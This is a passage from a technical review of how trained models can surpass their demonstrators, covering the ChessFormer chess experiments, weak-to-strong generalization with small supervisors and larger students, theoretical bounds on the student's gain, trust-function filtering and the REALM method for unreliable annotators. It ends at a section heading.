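Suppose two experts each play the right move 40% of the time and a bad move 60% of the time, but each prefers a different bad move. Their average puts 40% on the right move and 30% on each mistake. A model that samples from this average at temperature τ = 1 is right 40% of the time, like each expert. It is right 47% of the time at τ = 0.5 and about 90% at τ = 0.1, and its accuracy approaches 100% as τ approaches zero. Each expert plays a mistake more often than the right move, but the mistakes differ, so the right move wins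 a vote in which each expert can split a ballot among several moves.

Zhang and colleagues prove that the model beats the best expert at every temperature below some threshold if and only if always choosing the most likely output beats the best expert. This follows because the model's reward approaches that of the most likely output as the temperature falls to zero. Choosing the most likely output amounts to taking a vote among the experts, and whether that vote beats the best expert depends on the errors the experts make. Zhang and colleagues work through two cases in which it does.

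In the first case, a single expert picks an output at random with probability ρ and otherwise gives the best one. The best output is still the most frequent, so sampling at a low temperature removes every error. The reasoning is the same as for random label flips, with moves in place of labels. One expert is enough if their mistakes are scattered, but this is not guaranteed when a strong model learns from a single weaker one.

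In the second case, each of k experts is perfect in one domain and guesses uniformly elsewhere. With ten experts and 20 possible answers, a model trained on all of them gives the right answer a probability of 14.5%, with 10% coming from the expert who knows it and 4.5% from the other nine guessing. Each wrong answer gets 4.5%. On a test spread evenly over the domains, each expert scores 14.5%, and so does the model if it samples its answers. If it always picks the likeliest answer, it gets every question right, because the nine experts who don't know the answer spread their guesses over all 20 options. If those nine shared a wrong belief, the model would pick that answer instead.

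### The ChessFormer experiment

To test whether real players' mistakes scatter enough, Zhang and colleagues trained transformers with 50 million parameters on human games that Lichess published between January and October 2023. They named the models ChessFormer 1000, 1300 and 1500, after the highest player rating allowed in each one's training data. Each model learned to predict the next character in the text of a game. The text included the moves and the final result, but no ratings, picture of the board or rules.

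Each model then played 100 games against each of three levels of Stockfish, a strong chess program with adjustable strength. The researchers had first used games against Maia to rate those levels at about 1550, 1840 and 2140 on the Lichess scale. A model lost the game if it failed to write a legal move in five attempts.

At a temperature of 0.001, ChessFormer 1000 played at around 1450 and ChessFormer 1300 at around 1500, about 450 and 200 points above their caps, the highest player ratings in their training data. The error margins on the ratings of the Stockfish levels, 45 to 59 points, are small compared with these gains. A player rated 1450 would be expected to score about 93% of the points against one rated 1000. At a temperature of 1, neither model exceeded its cap, as the proof predicts. ChessFormer 1500 did not exceed its cap at any temperature.

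The theory assumes that several experts answer the same input, but most chess positions after about the fifteenth move occur only once in the data. The model therefore has to pool the choices that players made in similar positions, much as a classifier that sees each photograph once relies on similar photographs. As evidence that it can, Zhang and colleagues offer a map of the model's internal states, in which positions where one side has already won lie apart from openings. The map is suggestive, but it does not show that the model groups together positions that call for the same move.

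To find where the improvement comes from, the researchers also analysed 100 games that ChessFormer 1000 had played at τ = 0.001 against the weakest of the three Stockfish levels. For each of the model's moves, about 38 per game, they sampled 100 alternatives at τ = 1 and used Stockfish to estimate the chance of winning after each one. Finally, they counted how often the model's move was among Stockfish's top-ranked moves.

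| Temperature | Average chance of winning | Stockfish's first choice | In its top three | In its top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 37.80% | 22.6% | 44.0% | 56.3% |
| 0.75 | 38.79% | 25.1% | 47.8% | 60.4% |
| 0.001 | 39.95% | 29.6% | 54.3% | 66.9% |

The lowest temperature adds 2.15 percentage points to the chance of winning on an average move. The gain is small in many positions but exceeds five points in some. We would expect this if weak players mostly choose tolerable moves but occasionally blunder badly, and different players blunder in different positions. Even at its best, the model plays Stockfish's first choice less than a third of the time. The vote seems to help much more by avoiding bad moves than by finding the best one.

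### Why the third model stopped at its cap

Zhang and colleagues attribute the failure of ChessFormer 1500 to a lack of diversity in its data. They suggest that a player rated 1000 resembles a player rated 1500 who makes random mistakes, but that a player rated 1500 does not resemble a player rated 2000 who makes random mistakes. To test this, they measured how varied players' moves were in each data set, using the entropy of the moves played from a position divided by its largest possible value. The measure is 0 if everyone plays the same move and 1 if all legal moves are equally common. On average, it fell as the rating cap on the data rose from 1000 to 1300 to 1500.

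The ordering fits the explanation but is weak evidence for it. With three data sets, anything that changes steadily with rating would match the result. Measuring entropy also requires positions that occur often, so Zhang and colleagues used about 3,000 positions per data set, each with more than 100 recorded moves. These come mostly from openings and endgames and exclude most of the middle game, where many blunders happen. Entropy also doesn't distinguish harmful disagreement from harmless. It is high when players split among several good moves, even though a vote would have no mistakes to correct, and low when most players make the same mistake.

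Their more controlled test has a similar problem. Five simulated experts sorted random points into ten classes, each using a differently distorted copy of the true rule. A model trained on the experts' labels beat the best expert when the distortions were large and the temperature was low. But larger distortions make the experts less accurate as well as more varied, so the test does not isolate the effect of variety. In a further experiment, lower temperatures improved language models' answers to questions about Wikipedia passages, but the experiment did not compare the models with the people whose writing they had learned from.

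A competing explanation is that the model was too small. All three ChessFormers ended up near the same rating, whatever their cap, as would happen if this kind of model could reach only about 1500. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained a model of the same size on games averaging 1690, using code that the ChessFormer team later built on. Karvonen's model scored 64% against a Stockfish level rated around 1300, which implies a strength of about 1400. Karvonen describes the average rating of the games as above the model's capability. A version with half as many layers scored only 46% against the same opponent, so size did limit strength at this scale. Zhang and colleagues report only one size of ChessFormer. Training a larger one on the games capped at 1500 would help distinguish the two explanations.

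Karvonen's results also suggest that the vote may not be equal. The model learned to estimate the players' ratings from the moves so far, and adding a "high skill" direction to its internal state made it play better. The effect was largest in games that began with 20 random moves, where its score against Stockfish rose from 17% to 43%. Such openings apparently led the model to predict weak play. If ChessFormer learned to estimate ratings in the same way, its own sound moves would lead it to imitate the stronger players in its data. That could raise its rating towards the cap before any voting, but it would not explain how ChessFormer exceeded the cap by 450 points.

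Allie, a larger chess model with 355 million parameters, provides a separate test at higher ratings. Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024), in *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, trained it on 91 million Lichess games and gave it the players' ratings as an input so that it could imitate a chosen level. When Allie sampled moves at its opponents' level, it performed at 1134 against players rated around 1100, but at only 2136 against players rated 2500. Always choosing the most likely move raised the second figure to 2260, still 240 points short. At that level, Allie played worse than the people it was imitating, so a vote over its predictions could not be expected to beat them.

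The shortfall disappeared when Allie looked ahead. It used its own predictions of human moves and of who would win to explore about 50 continuations per move on average, with more where a person would think longer, and performed at a rating of 2528. A single pass through the network apparently does not do enough of the calculation that strong players do. Looking ahead is not strictly necessary, though. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026), a paper on an unrelated system with almost the same name as ChessFormer, notes that networks trained on the output of strong chess engines reach grandmaster level without search. Model size may not be the main constraint for Allie, since Zhang, Jacob and colleagues found that doubling it did little to improve predictions of human moves, and thought the supply of games mattered more. But their models were much larger than ChessFormer, and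 predicting moves is not the same as playing well. Too little diversity, capacity or calculation could each have stopped ChessFormer 1500 from outplaying the players it learned from, and the published experiments do not settle which did.

### Blunders that many players share

If most players make the same blunder, a majority vote among them cannot correct it. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) collected more than a million chess positions where most low-rated players appear to blunder. They used Maia-2, a single network that predicts the most likely move for players of a given rating. In each position, its prediction for the lowest ratings is a blunder that lowers the chance of winning by more than ten percentage points, and its prediction for higher ratings is the best move. Because the positions were selected for this pattern, the total doesn't measure how common such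 blunders are.

Retraining only Maia-2's last layer, with the best moves as targets, raised the share of best moves in the lowest rating band from 14.4% to 82.8%. The network therefore still computes most of what it needs to find the best move while it imitates a weak player. This does not show that weak players' games alone would have taught it as much, since Maia-2 also learned from strong players and the retraining supplied the right answers.

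### Denoising, selection and generalisation

Abreu and colleagues call the ChessFormer effect skill denoising, and describe two other ways a model can beat its sources, skill selection and skill generalisation. Denoising keeps the two assumptions behind the vote, that all experts write about the same inputs and that the test inputs are of a kind that appears in the training data. Skill selection drops the first assumption, so experts can write about different things. Skill generalisation drops both, so the test can also contain inputs that nobody in the data has answered.

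All three tests used a knowledge graph, a network of about 54,500 invented facts linking 25,000 fictional entities. The denoising test was the GPT-2 experiment from the first section, in which a model trained on 100 experts who each knew 20% of the facts got more than 80% right. The number of experts matters because 20% is far from a majority. With five experts, the true answer gets one vote on average, the same as any false one. If no two false beliefs coincide, the true answer wins outright 26% of the time, and random tie-breaking raises that to about 34%. With 100 experts, the true answer gets about 20 votes, and the rest are spread across false answers.

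To test selection, Abreu and colleagues divided the graph into 5,000 areas of expertise and varied how strictly the experts kept to what they knew. At the loosest setting, experts were five times as likely to mention a fact from an area they knew fully as one from an area they knew nothing about. At the strictest, they never wrote about areas where they knew nothing. With enough experts, the model became almost perfectly accurate, even when each expert knew only 1% or 10% of the graph, and stricter specialisation helped. Abreu and colleagues present selection as the remedy for misconceptions that non-experts share, but the experiment, as they describe it, again gives each expert separate random errors, which a vote could also remove. It therefore shows that specialisation helps, but not how well it can overcome a misconception that non-experts truly share.

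Generalisation was harder. In a typical query, the model had to name the head of government of the place where a character died, when one expert knew the place of death and another knew who governed it. The experts in this test made no errors, so the only difficulty was combining what they knew. A language model with a billion parameters learned all the single facts almost perfectly, along with 80,000 two-step facts that each lay within one expert's knowledge. It correctly answered 34% of the queries that crossed between experts, compared with 20% for a simple guessing rule. Varying the phrasing of the single-fact paragraphs raised the model's score to 37%. The score rose above 60% when the model could write down the intermediate answer first, which turns generalisation into selection because some expert has answered each step.

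The noisy-label theory in the previous section covers only denoising. It can describe the labels that result from selection, using an error rate that varies from input to input, but it usually takes that rate as given, whereas selection explains the rate by who chose to write. The theory doesn't cover generalisation, because Angluin and Laird's guarantee applies to unseen inputs only if they come from the same distribution as the training examples.

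Zhang, Zhu and colleagues caution that denoising is not evidence that a model can produce novel solutions beyond the reach of human experts. A vote can only select an output that some voters would give. ChessFormer 1000 plays whole games that no player rated below 1000 could be expected to play, but the games consist of moves that such players often choose. The two-step queries go a little further because no single expert could answer them, but every fact in the answer was already in the data. Abreu and colleagues say that their taxonomy does not cover skill discovery.

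## A strong model trained on a weak model's labels

The players in the chess data made different mistakes, so a vote among them could remove many of those mistakes. A single demonstrator model allows no such vote, because it always gives the same answer to the same input. The reasoning in the first section implies that a student that fits those answers perfectly should score exactly what the demonstrator scores. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) tested this at OpenAI in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, using small language models as demonstrators and larger ones as students. This setup was a stand-in for a future in which people supervise models more capable than themselves. The researchers had the right answer to every question, so they knew which demonstrations were wrong.

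### Performance gap recovered

The experiment has three steps:

1. Fine-tune a small pretrained model on questions with right answers. This model is the weak supervisor, and it then labels a second set of questions.
2. Fine-tune a larger pretrained model, the student, on the supervisor's labels.
3. Fine-tune another copy of the larger model on right answers, to measure how well the student could have done.

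Burns and colleagues summarise the outcome as the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student's score − supervisor's score) / (score with right answers − supervisor's score)

A PGR of 0 means the student did no better than its supervisor, and 100% means it did as well as it would have with correct labels. In one test, the supervisor was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012 that labels 56.6% of the test photographs correctly. The student was a classifier built on DINO, a network trained on images without labels. The student scored 64.2% after training on AlexNet's labels and 74.9% after training on correct labels, so its PGR was (64.2 − 56.6) / (74.9 − 56.6), or 41.5%. A student built on a smaller DINO network scored only 60.7% with AlexNet's labels, but its PGR was higher, at 58%, because correct labels would have raised its score only to 63.7%.

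### Language tasks, chess and reward modelling

The main experiments used models from the GPT-4 family, whose pretraining compute spanned seven orders of magnitude.

| Setting | What the student had to do | PGR with ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language benchmarks | Answer yes/no questions | Above 20% even with very weak supervisors, often above 50% for the largest students |
| Chess puzzles | Find the best move | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, above 40% for some small gaps in size |
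| Reward modelling | Predict which of two chatbot replies people preferred | About 10%, almost never above 20% |

Students beat their supervisors in almost every pairing. On the language benchmarks, PGR rose with the size of the student. On chess puzzles, it fell as students got larger. Some large students with much weaker supervisors did worse than the same model with no puzzle training, so a student can outscore its supervisor and still be made worse by training on its labels.

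Burns and colleagues used the weak supervisor's labels to train a slightly larger model, which then labelled new examples for a still larger one, and so on up to the largest student. This raised the performance gap recovered (PGR) on chess puzzles, but made little difference on the language tasks and none in reward modelling.

Burns and colleagues think the student improves because pretraining has already given it most of the knowledge it needs, so the labels only have to show it which task to do. Two results support this. On many of the language tasks, the largest models did about as well with five correct examples in the prompt as after fine-tuning. The researchers also used correct answers to fit a simple linear classifier to the students' internal states. It scored 72% on average before any fine-tuning and 78% after fine-tuning on the weak labels, compared with 82% for full fine-tuning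 on correct answers. Training on partly wrong labels made the correct answers easier to read from the student's internal state, and the classifier was noticeably more accurate than the student's own answers.

### How the student comes to copy errors

Burns and colleagues expect performance gap recovered (PGR) to be zero with unlimited data, because the student would then reproduce the supervisor exactly. Their students trained on limited data, usually for only one or two passes, and still moved toward reproducing the supervisor. In reward modelling, when the student was much larger than the supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the data. Stopping at the best moment would have raised PGR by about 5 percentage points in reward modelling and 15 on the language tasks, but finding that moment requires the correct answers. On the language tasks, stopping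 when the student best matched held-out weak labels gave only about a third of that gain.

The students' agreement with their supervisors also shows copying. Suppose a supervisor is right on 70% of yes/no questions. A student that answered every question correctly would agree with it on 70% of them. Each supervisor error the student copies raises agreement, and each new error it makes lowers agreement. Agreement above 70% therefore means the student has copied more errors than it has added. Burns and colleagues often found agreement noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy.

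Larger students copied fewer errors than smaller ones, although they had more capacity to fit the labels. This suggests that a small model's mistakes follow patterns that a large pretrained model does not easily learn from limited data. To test whether the pattern matters, Burns and colleagues trained linear classifiers on one model's internal features for a set of science questions:

- When the supervisor used only some of the student's features, the student could reproduce its errors exactly, and it improved little on the supervisor.
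- When they flipped right answers at random until the labels were equally inaccurate, the student became much more accurate than its labels.
- When they added random flips to the labels of a supervisor that the student could reproduce, the student recovered roughly that supervisor's accuracy. It removed the random errors and kept the systematic ones.

The theory of label noise predicts this. The supervisor's error rate was the same in the first two tests, so it can't explain the difference between them.

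### The confidence loss

Burns and colleagues then changed the training loss so that the student could keep an answer when its supervisor disagreed. For a yes/no question, let w be the supervisor's probability of "yes", f the student's probability, and f̂ the student's current answer, rounded to 1 or 0. With CE for cross-entropy, the new loss is

L = (1 − α) CE(f, w) + α CE(f, f̂)

Cross-entropy is linear in the target, so this is the same as training the student towards a single corrected label, (1 − α)w + αf̂. The weight α starts at zero and rises over the first fifth of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others. For example, when α is 0.75 and the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.9, a student that currently answers "no" has a target for "yes" of 0.25 × 0.9, or 0.225. If it answers "yes", the target is 0.975.

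This is a form of loss correction without a transition matrix. It assumes that the student's own answers are a good guide to where the supervisor errs, rather than estimating how often it errs. The student has to learn the task from the supervisor early on, because once α reaches one half, the target never gives the supervisor's answer more weight than the student's. Any error the student has copied by then also becomes harder to remove.

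The confidence loss raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80% with the smallest supervisor and the largest student. On many of the benchmarks, the student did almost as well as if it had been trained on correct labels. The loss also led the student to copy fewer of the supervisor's errors and lose less accuracy late in training.

The confidence loss made small students do slightly worse and helped little when student and supervisor were close in size. It also relies on knowing how common each answer should be. Burns and colleagues had balanced their data, so they set the rounding threshold to make half of the student's answers in each batch "yes". That is practical only when there are few possible answers. When they made copying trivially easy by adding a sentence to each question stating the supervisor's opinion, the average PGR fell from about 20% to 0.2%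 with ordinary training, and from about 80% to 4.6% with the confidence loss.

An existing loss designed to withstand label noise did not improve on ordinary cross-entropy. Loss correction had also added less than a percentage point on real clothing photographs. In both cases the label errors depended on the input, and these methods do not model that dependence.

### Errors that the student cannot represent

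Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove how much a student must gain in one setting. The student predicts a number, and its error is the average squared difference between its predictions and the true values. They call the same measure between student and supervisor the misfit. After training on unlimited weak labels,

student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit

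In the proof, each possible prediction rule is a point, and the squared distance between two rules is the average squared difference between their predictions. Training moves the student to the point in its own set of rules that is closest to the supervisor. If that set is a flat surface containing the true rule, the line from supervisor to student meets the surface at a right angle. By Pythagoras, the supervisor's squared distance from the truth then equals the student's squared distance from the truth plus the misfit, which is the squared distance between student and supervisor. If the set is only convex (it contains every mixture of its members), the angle can be wider than a right angle, and the student's squared distance from the truth is smaller than the supervisor's by at least the misfit.

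The student therefore learns only the part of the supervisor's error that it can represent. The misfit is useful in practice because developers can measure it without knowing the correct answers. In experiments on artificial data and on predicting properties of molecules, Charikar and colleagues found that the gain almost exactly equaled the misfit.

The result depends on the student being able to represent the truth. When Charikar and colleagues swapped the two models, so that a good model supervised a poor one, the misfit (the disagreement between them) measured how much accuracy the student had lost. A large misfit therefore indicates a gain only if the student is the better model. Their theorem also doesn't cover classification, but *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends it to cross-entropy, with the misfit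 measured as a Kullback–Leibler divergence.

Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, give an exact formula that also covers students unable to represent the truth. It applies to a student that finds the best fit within a fixed linear set of rules:

student's risk = A + the part of the supervisor's error that the student can represent

Risk here means average squared error, and A is the risk that would remain if the student learned from correct answers. In the two-dimensional example, A is 2. The supervisors' average squared error is 5 in two different worlds, the sum of a component of size 4 and one of size 1. The student can represent only one of the two components.

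| | Supervisors' risk | Error the student can represent | Error it cannot represent | Student's risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First world | 5 | 1 | 4 | 2 + 1 = 3 |
| Second world | 5 | 4 | 1 | 2 + 4 = 6 |

Suppose there is one supervisor, and each input has two unrelated features, u and v, each equally likely to be +1 or −1. The correct answer depends only on u, and the student can use only u. If the supervisor's error is u + 2v, the student learns the u part and ignores the 2v, so its average squared error is 1. If the supervisor's error is 2u + v, the student learns the 2u part, so its average squared error is 4. The supervisor's average squared error is 1 + 4 = 5 in both cases, but the second student improves on it much less than the first.

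If the student could represent the truth, A would be zero and the student's risks would be 1 and 4, both below 5. The gains would then equal the misfits, as Charikar and colleagues prove.

A demonstrator's error rate therefore does not determine how well the student can do. The section on classifiers reached a similar conclusion by varying how errors were spread over the questions. Li and Cai show that even knowing exactly how large the supervisors' errors are, and how they correlate, would not be enough to determine the student's risk. If A is 2 and a supervisor's risk is 5, the student's risk can be anything from 2 to 7, depending on how the errors relate to what the student can learn.

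A simulation ranked supervisors by accuracy and by how much they helped the student. The rank correlation was 0.70 when the errors pointed equally in all directions and only 0.34 when they had more structure. The paper's experiments all used synthetic data and leave open how often the two rankings diverge in practice.

### Training time as a limit on copying

A large language model can learn to reproduce most of a small model's mistakes if it trains on them for long enough. The geometric results therefore cannot fully explain why GPT-4 outperformed its supervisors. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) shows with two small image-style networks that how long the student trains also matters.

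Each artificial input contains random noise and two signals, which may be both easy, both hard or one of each. The supervisor, a linear network, can learn the easy signals, but the hard ones may appear with either sign, so they tend to cancel in its sums. On inputs with only hard signals, it is right half the time. If such inputs make up 20% of the total, its error rate is at least 10%.

The student has a nonlinear layer that can detect a hard signal with either sign. It learns what the hard signals mean from inputs that contain both an easy and a hard signal, which the supervisor usually labels correctly because of the easy one. It can then classify the hard inputs on which the supervisor was guessing. Oh and colleagues prove that, with enough data, the student reaches nearly zero test error while it still disagrees with many of the supervisor's wrong labels. In their experiments, test error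 rose back to about the supervisor's level when they kept training until the student fitted every label, but they did not prove this.

Burns and colleagues saw the same rise and fall in their student models. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives error bounds for classification and likewise advises against training too long on weak labels. Neither analysis gives developers who lack the correct answers a reliable way to know when to stop training.

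### Why rewriting the labels leaves some error

Another approach, called label refinement, is to have the strong model improve the weak labels before it trains on them. The strong model reads several questions with the weak model's answers, then writes its own answer to a new question. Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues (2025) prove in *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* that, under certain assumptions, neither this method nor direct training on weak labels can remove all the error, even with unlimited data.

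They assume that a language model answers a question by inferring which of several hidden concepts applies, such as a particular task or style of reasoning. The strong model already answers well under each concept, but it applies the concepts in the wrong proportions. The weak model's answers are evidence about the proportions that the developer wants. Write q(j) for the share of cases that call for concept j, and P(k | j) for the probability that the strong model infers concept k from the weak answers when j is right. Refined answers then follow concept k with frequency

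q̂(k) = Σⱼ q(j) P(k | j)

P works like the transition matrix for wrong labels, with concepts in place of classes. If one concept is always right and the strong model infers a different one 10% of the time, then 10% of the refined answers follow the wrong concept. Collecting more questions doesn't reduce that share. Direct training instead fails because it combines the strong model's original data with the weak labels, and both are biased.

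Somerstep and colleagues describe a procedure that reaches the right answers in this setting using deconvolution, a way of undoing such mixing, but they consider it impractical for real tasks. Their theorem concerns whether any error remains, so it is compatible with the large gains that Burns and colleagues found. But it means that the strong model's ability to reinterpret weak answers is not enough by itself to eliminate their errors.

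### Trust functions

Developers could also discard the labels that are probably wrong, if they could identify them. They cannot tell from weak labels alone whether training on them will help; they also need right answers. Li and Cai construct two worlds with the same inputs, supervisors and trained students, but different right answers. In one, a student's squared error is 1 higher than its supervisor's, and in the other it is 3 lower.

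In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) use the correct answers from a related task to train a small network, called a trust function. The trust function uses a weak model's internal state after it has finished answering to predict whether the answer is correct. For general knowledge, they trained it on MMLU, a large multiple-choice benchmark, then used it to score the weak model's answers on five other benchmarks. The students trained only on the highest-scoring answers, about 98% of which were correct.

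The table gives average accuracy in per cent on the five benchmarks. OLMo2 and Qwen3 are families of open models, and the number after each name is the model's size in billions of parameters.

| Supervisor and its accuracy | Student | No fine-tuning | Random weak labels | Trusted weak labels | Right labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B, 43.1 | OLMo2-7B | 65.1 | 69.3 | 73.7 | 73.8 |
| OLMo2-1B, 43.1 | OLMo2-13B | 73.8 | 74.7 | 80.9 | 81.2 |
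| Qwen3-0.6B, 52.6 | Qwen3-14B | 79.4 | 86.0 | 87.1 | 87.0 |

Correct labels would have raised OLMo2-13B's accuracy by 7.4 points. Random weak labels raised it by 0.9 points, or 12.2% of that gain, and trusted weak labels raised it by 7.1 points, or 95.9%. Qwen3-14B had less to gain from filtering because random weak labels already gave it 86.8% of the improvement possible with correct labels.

Uzunoğlu and colleagues call this percentage "recovery". Unlike PGR, it starts from the student's score before fine-tuning rather than the supervisor's score. OLMo2-13B would have a PGR of 81% before any fine-tuning, 83% with random weak labels and 99% with trusted ones. When a student already scores much higher than its supervisor, PGR mostly measures that initial lead, and recovery better measures what the labels contributed.

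Selecting answers by the weak model's stated probabilities was much less effective, recovering 17.6% for OLMo2-13B. Burns and colleagues had also found that keeping only the labels the supervisor was most confident about helped only when the labels were very inaccurate. The weak model's internal state seems to contain information about its errors that its stated probabilities do not.

Filtering leaves mainly the labels that the weak model got right, much as the lawyer and the doctor each wrote only about their own field. To use this method, the developer needs correct answers to similar questions in the same format, because the trust function became less reliable when the format changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess puzzles. The developer must also be able to read the weak model's internal state, so the same method can't be used on a human demonstrator.

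### Whether people's errors are easier to copy

Burns and colleagues used weak models to stand in for people, but they give two reasons why their results may be too optimistic. The first is that their students had learned from text written by people, which already contains good answers to many of the test questions. A future model may need abilities that no human text demonstrates, and weak labels may draw those out less well. The AlexNet experiment partly answers this concern, because DINO was trained without labels and the students built on it still recovered about half of the gap.

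The second reason bears more directly on the demonstrator ceiling. Pretraining on human text teaches a model to predict what people will say, including their mistakes, but does not specifically teach it to predict a smaller model's mistakes. A student may therefore copy human errors much more easily. Its situation would then be closer to the test in which every question stated the supervisor's opinion, where the gains almost disappeared.

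The worked example shows how this could happen. Suppose a pretrained model could follow either of two rules, "give the true answer" or "give the answer that most people give". The rules differ only on the misconception questions. The first matches 80% of the demonstrators' answers, and the second matches 83%. With one answer per question, about 300 demonstrations would usually be enough to favour the second rule. A student that followed it would still score 90% overall, even though it had learned to predict people's answers instead of the true ones.

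A small model's errors come largely from limited capability. They tend to fall on hard questions, and a larger model may find no consistent rule in them. Some human errors, such as slips and failures on difficult problems, are similar, and the experiments are probably a fair guide to those. The experiments are a poor guide to widely held misconceptions, which often appear in a model's training text. Burns and colleagues suggested checking the comparison by having eight- and nine-year-old children label data for a strong model, but did not run that experiment.

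## Language models fine-tuned on unreliable annotations

Human labels usually come from many annotators who differ in care and skill, rather than from a single weak supervisor. A developer who records which annotator gave each label can use this to work out whose labels to trust. *REALM* (Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues, 2026) presents a method of the same name that estimates each annotator's reliability while fine-tuning a language model on their labels, without using any answers known to be correct.

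### A reliability for each annotator

The task is to choose one of K labels, which the prompt lists as lettered options. Annotator i has an unknown reliability βᵢ between 0 and 1. With probability βᵢ the annotator's label follows the model's own distribution q, and otherwise it is an even guess among the K options:

P(annotator i records y on input x) = βᵢ q(y | x) + (1 − βᵢ)/K

The loss is the negative log of this probability, summed over all recorded labels. If every β is 1, the loss is ordinary cross-entropy. Otherwise it is a forward correction with a separate transition matrix for each annotator, and each matrix has one unknown parameter.

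Training adjusts the β values and the model's weights at the same time. The program stores each β as an unrestricted number, which a logistic function maps to a value between 0 and 1. These numbers have a higher learning rate than the model's weights. The developer discards the β values after training.

Differentiating the loss shows what this does to a single label. The model's update is the ordinary one multiplied by

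w = βᵢ q(y | x) / [ βᵢ q(y | x) + (1 − βᵢ)/K ]

which is the probability, on REALM's assumptions, that the annotator was not guessing. Suppose the model gives the recorded answer to a four-option question a probability of only 0.05. Then w is 0.64 for an annotator with a β of 0.9, and 0.02 for one with a β of 0.1. A reliable annotator can still correct the model, but an unreliable one who contradicts it has almost no effect.

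### What identifies reliability

Subtracting 1/K from both sides of the likelihood gives

P(annotator i records y on x) − 1/K = βᵢ [ q(y | x) − 1/K ]

On any input, all annotators lean towards the same answers, and β measures how strongly each one does. If one annotator's labels are twice as far from uniform guessing as another's, the first annotator's β is twice as large. Annotators can be compared even when no two of them label the same item, because the model links similar items. This comparison gives only the ratios between β values, and finding the values themselves requires some inputs whose answers are certain, such as the "perfect examples" of Patrini and colleagues.

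In the worked example, all demonstrators are equally skilled, and any shared β from 0.7 to 1 fits their answers exactly, so the labels cannot determine its value. Knowing who gave each answer does not help if everyone errs in the same way. At β = 1 there is no correction, and a sampling model scores 80%. At β = 0.7 it scores about 93%, but its accuracy on the misconception questions falls from 35% to 29%.

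Unreliable annotators who agree with one another are a harder case. Ghiasvand and colleagues simulated three annotators on PIQA, a test of physical common sense with two options per question. One annotator was right 90% of the time and the other two 10%. With only two options, those two usually give the same wrong answer, although Ghiasvand and colleagues call them near-random. Treating them as reliable and the accurate annotator as guessing fits the labels better than the reverse, with an average loss of about 0.45 against 0.57.

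REALM still found the reliable annotator, but only when the β values changed quickly. A mid-sized model scored 65.7% when the learning rate for β was high, close to the 67.7% it reached when trained on correct labels. At low rates it scored 39% to 42%, which is below chance. Ghiasvand and colleagues explain that when the β values change slowly, the model learns the wrong labels first. Since the data were the same each time, the model's knowledge from pretraining was probably the deciding factor. The PIQA labels did not identify the reliable annotator, and a model that started with the same misconception as the majority would presumably have treated the majority as reliable.

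### Results with simulated and real annotators

The simulations used Flan-T5, a family of language models, at 80, 250 and 780 million parameters, and five multiple-choice data sets. Each question had one label from one of three annotators. REALM beat ordinary fine-tuning in 152 of 162 configurations, by 5.0 points on average. The gains were largest when only one of the three annotators was reliable. When the other two made random errors, the largest model averaged 64.4% accuracy with REALM, 47.1% with ordinary fine-tuning, and 70.7% when trained on correct labels. Much of the gain from REALM came from PIQA, where ordinary fine-tuning taught the model the wrong answers and its accuracy was only 26%. Without PIQA, the average gain falls from 17 points to 9. With two reliable annotators out of three, the average gain across all five data sets was 3.3 points.

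An annotator's β should be lower than their accuracy, because some correct answers are lucky guesses. An annotator who is right half the time on four-option questions should have a β of 0.33. Ghiasvand and colleagues compare the estimates with accuracy and describe the low ones as shrunk towards zero, but these are better than they first appear. On OpenBookQA, a four-option science test, the estimate for such an annotator was 0.33. On PubMedQA, a medical test with three options, it was 0.82 when it should have been 0.25. The PubMedQA model trained on the same 450 examples about 28 times, and a model that has begun to memorise an annotator's labels will give them high probabilities whether or not they are right.

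The simulations also included non-random errors. In one test, each annotator's mistakes always fell a fixed number of options away from the right answer. The largest model still gained 2.5 to 10.5 points on the three data sets with four or five options. The results with two or three options are not very informative, because the shift as defined can land back on the right answer. However, the shift differed between annotators, so their errors did not coincide.

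Ghiasvand and colleagues used four datasets with real annotations: comments labelled as personal attacks (WikiAttack), comments labelled as toxic (WikiToxicity), sentences from film reviews (SentPolarity), and Reddit comments labelled by emotion (GoEmotions). The table gives accuracy in per cent for the 250-million-parameter model. Dawid–Skene, a method from 1979, estimates a full transition matrix for each annotator, then assigns one label to each item before training starts.

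| Data set | One label per item, ordinary | One label per item, REALM | All labels, majority vote | All labels, Dawid–Skene | All labels, REALM | Right labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiAttack | 84.7 | 92.4 | 84.9 | 91.6 | 93.5 | 96.3 |
| WikiToxicity | 63.7 | 67.8 | 66.6 | 69.9 | 73.1 | 74.4 |
| SentPolarity | 84.2 | 87.0 | 86.7 | 88.6 | 89.3 | 90.8 |
| GoEmotions | 62.1 | 62.5 | 61.6 | 60.6 | 61.5 | 70.2 |

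REALM's lead on the first three sets is partly due to how the annotators were chosen. Ghiasvand and colleagues kept only those who agreed with the right labels least and most often, for example 150 of each out of 4,048 on WikiAttack. The gain would probably be smaller with an ordinary pool, where many people fall in between. GoEmotions served as a control because its raters were trained and of similar quality. Right labels would have added about eight points there, but REALM made almost no difference, so knowing which rater gave each label did little to close that gap.

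### Which errors do most harm

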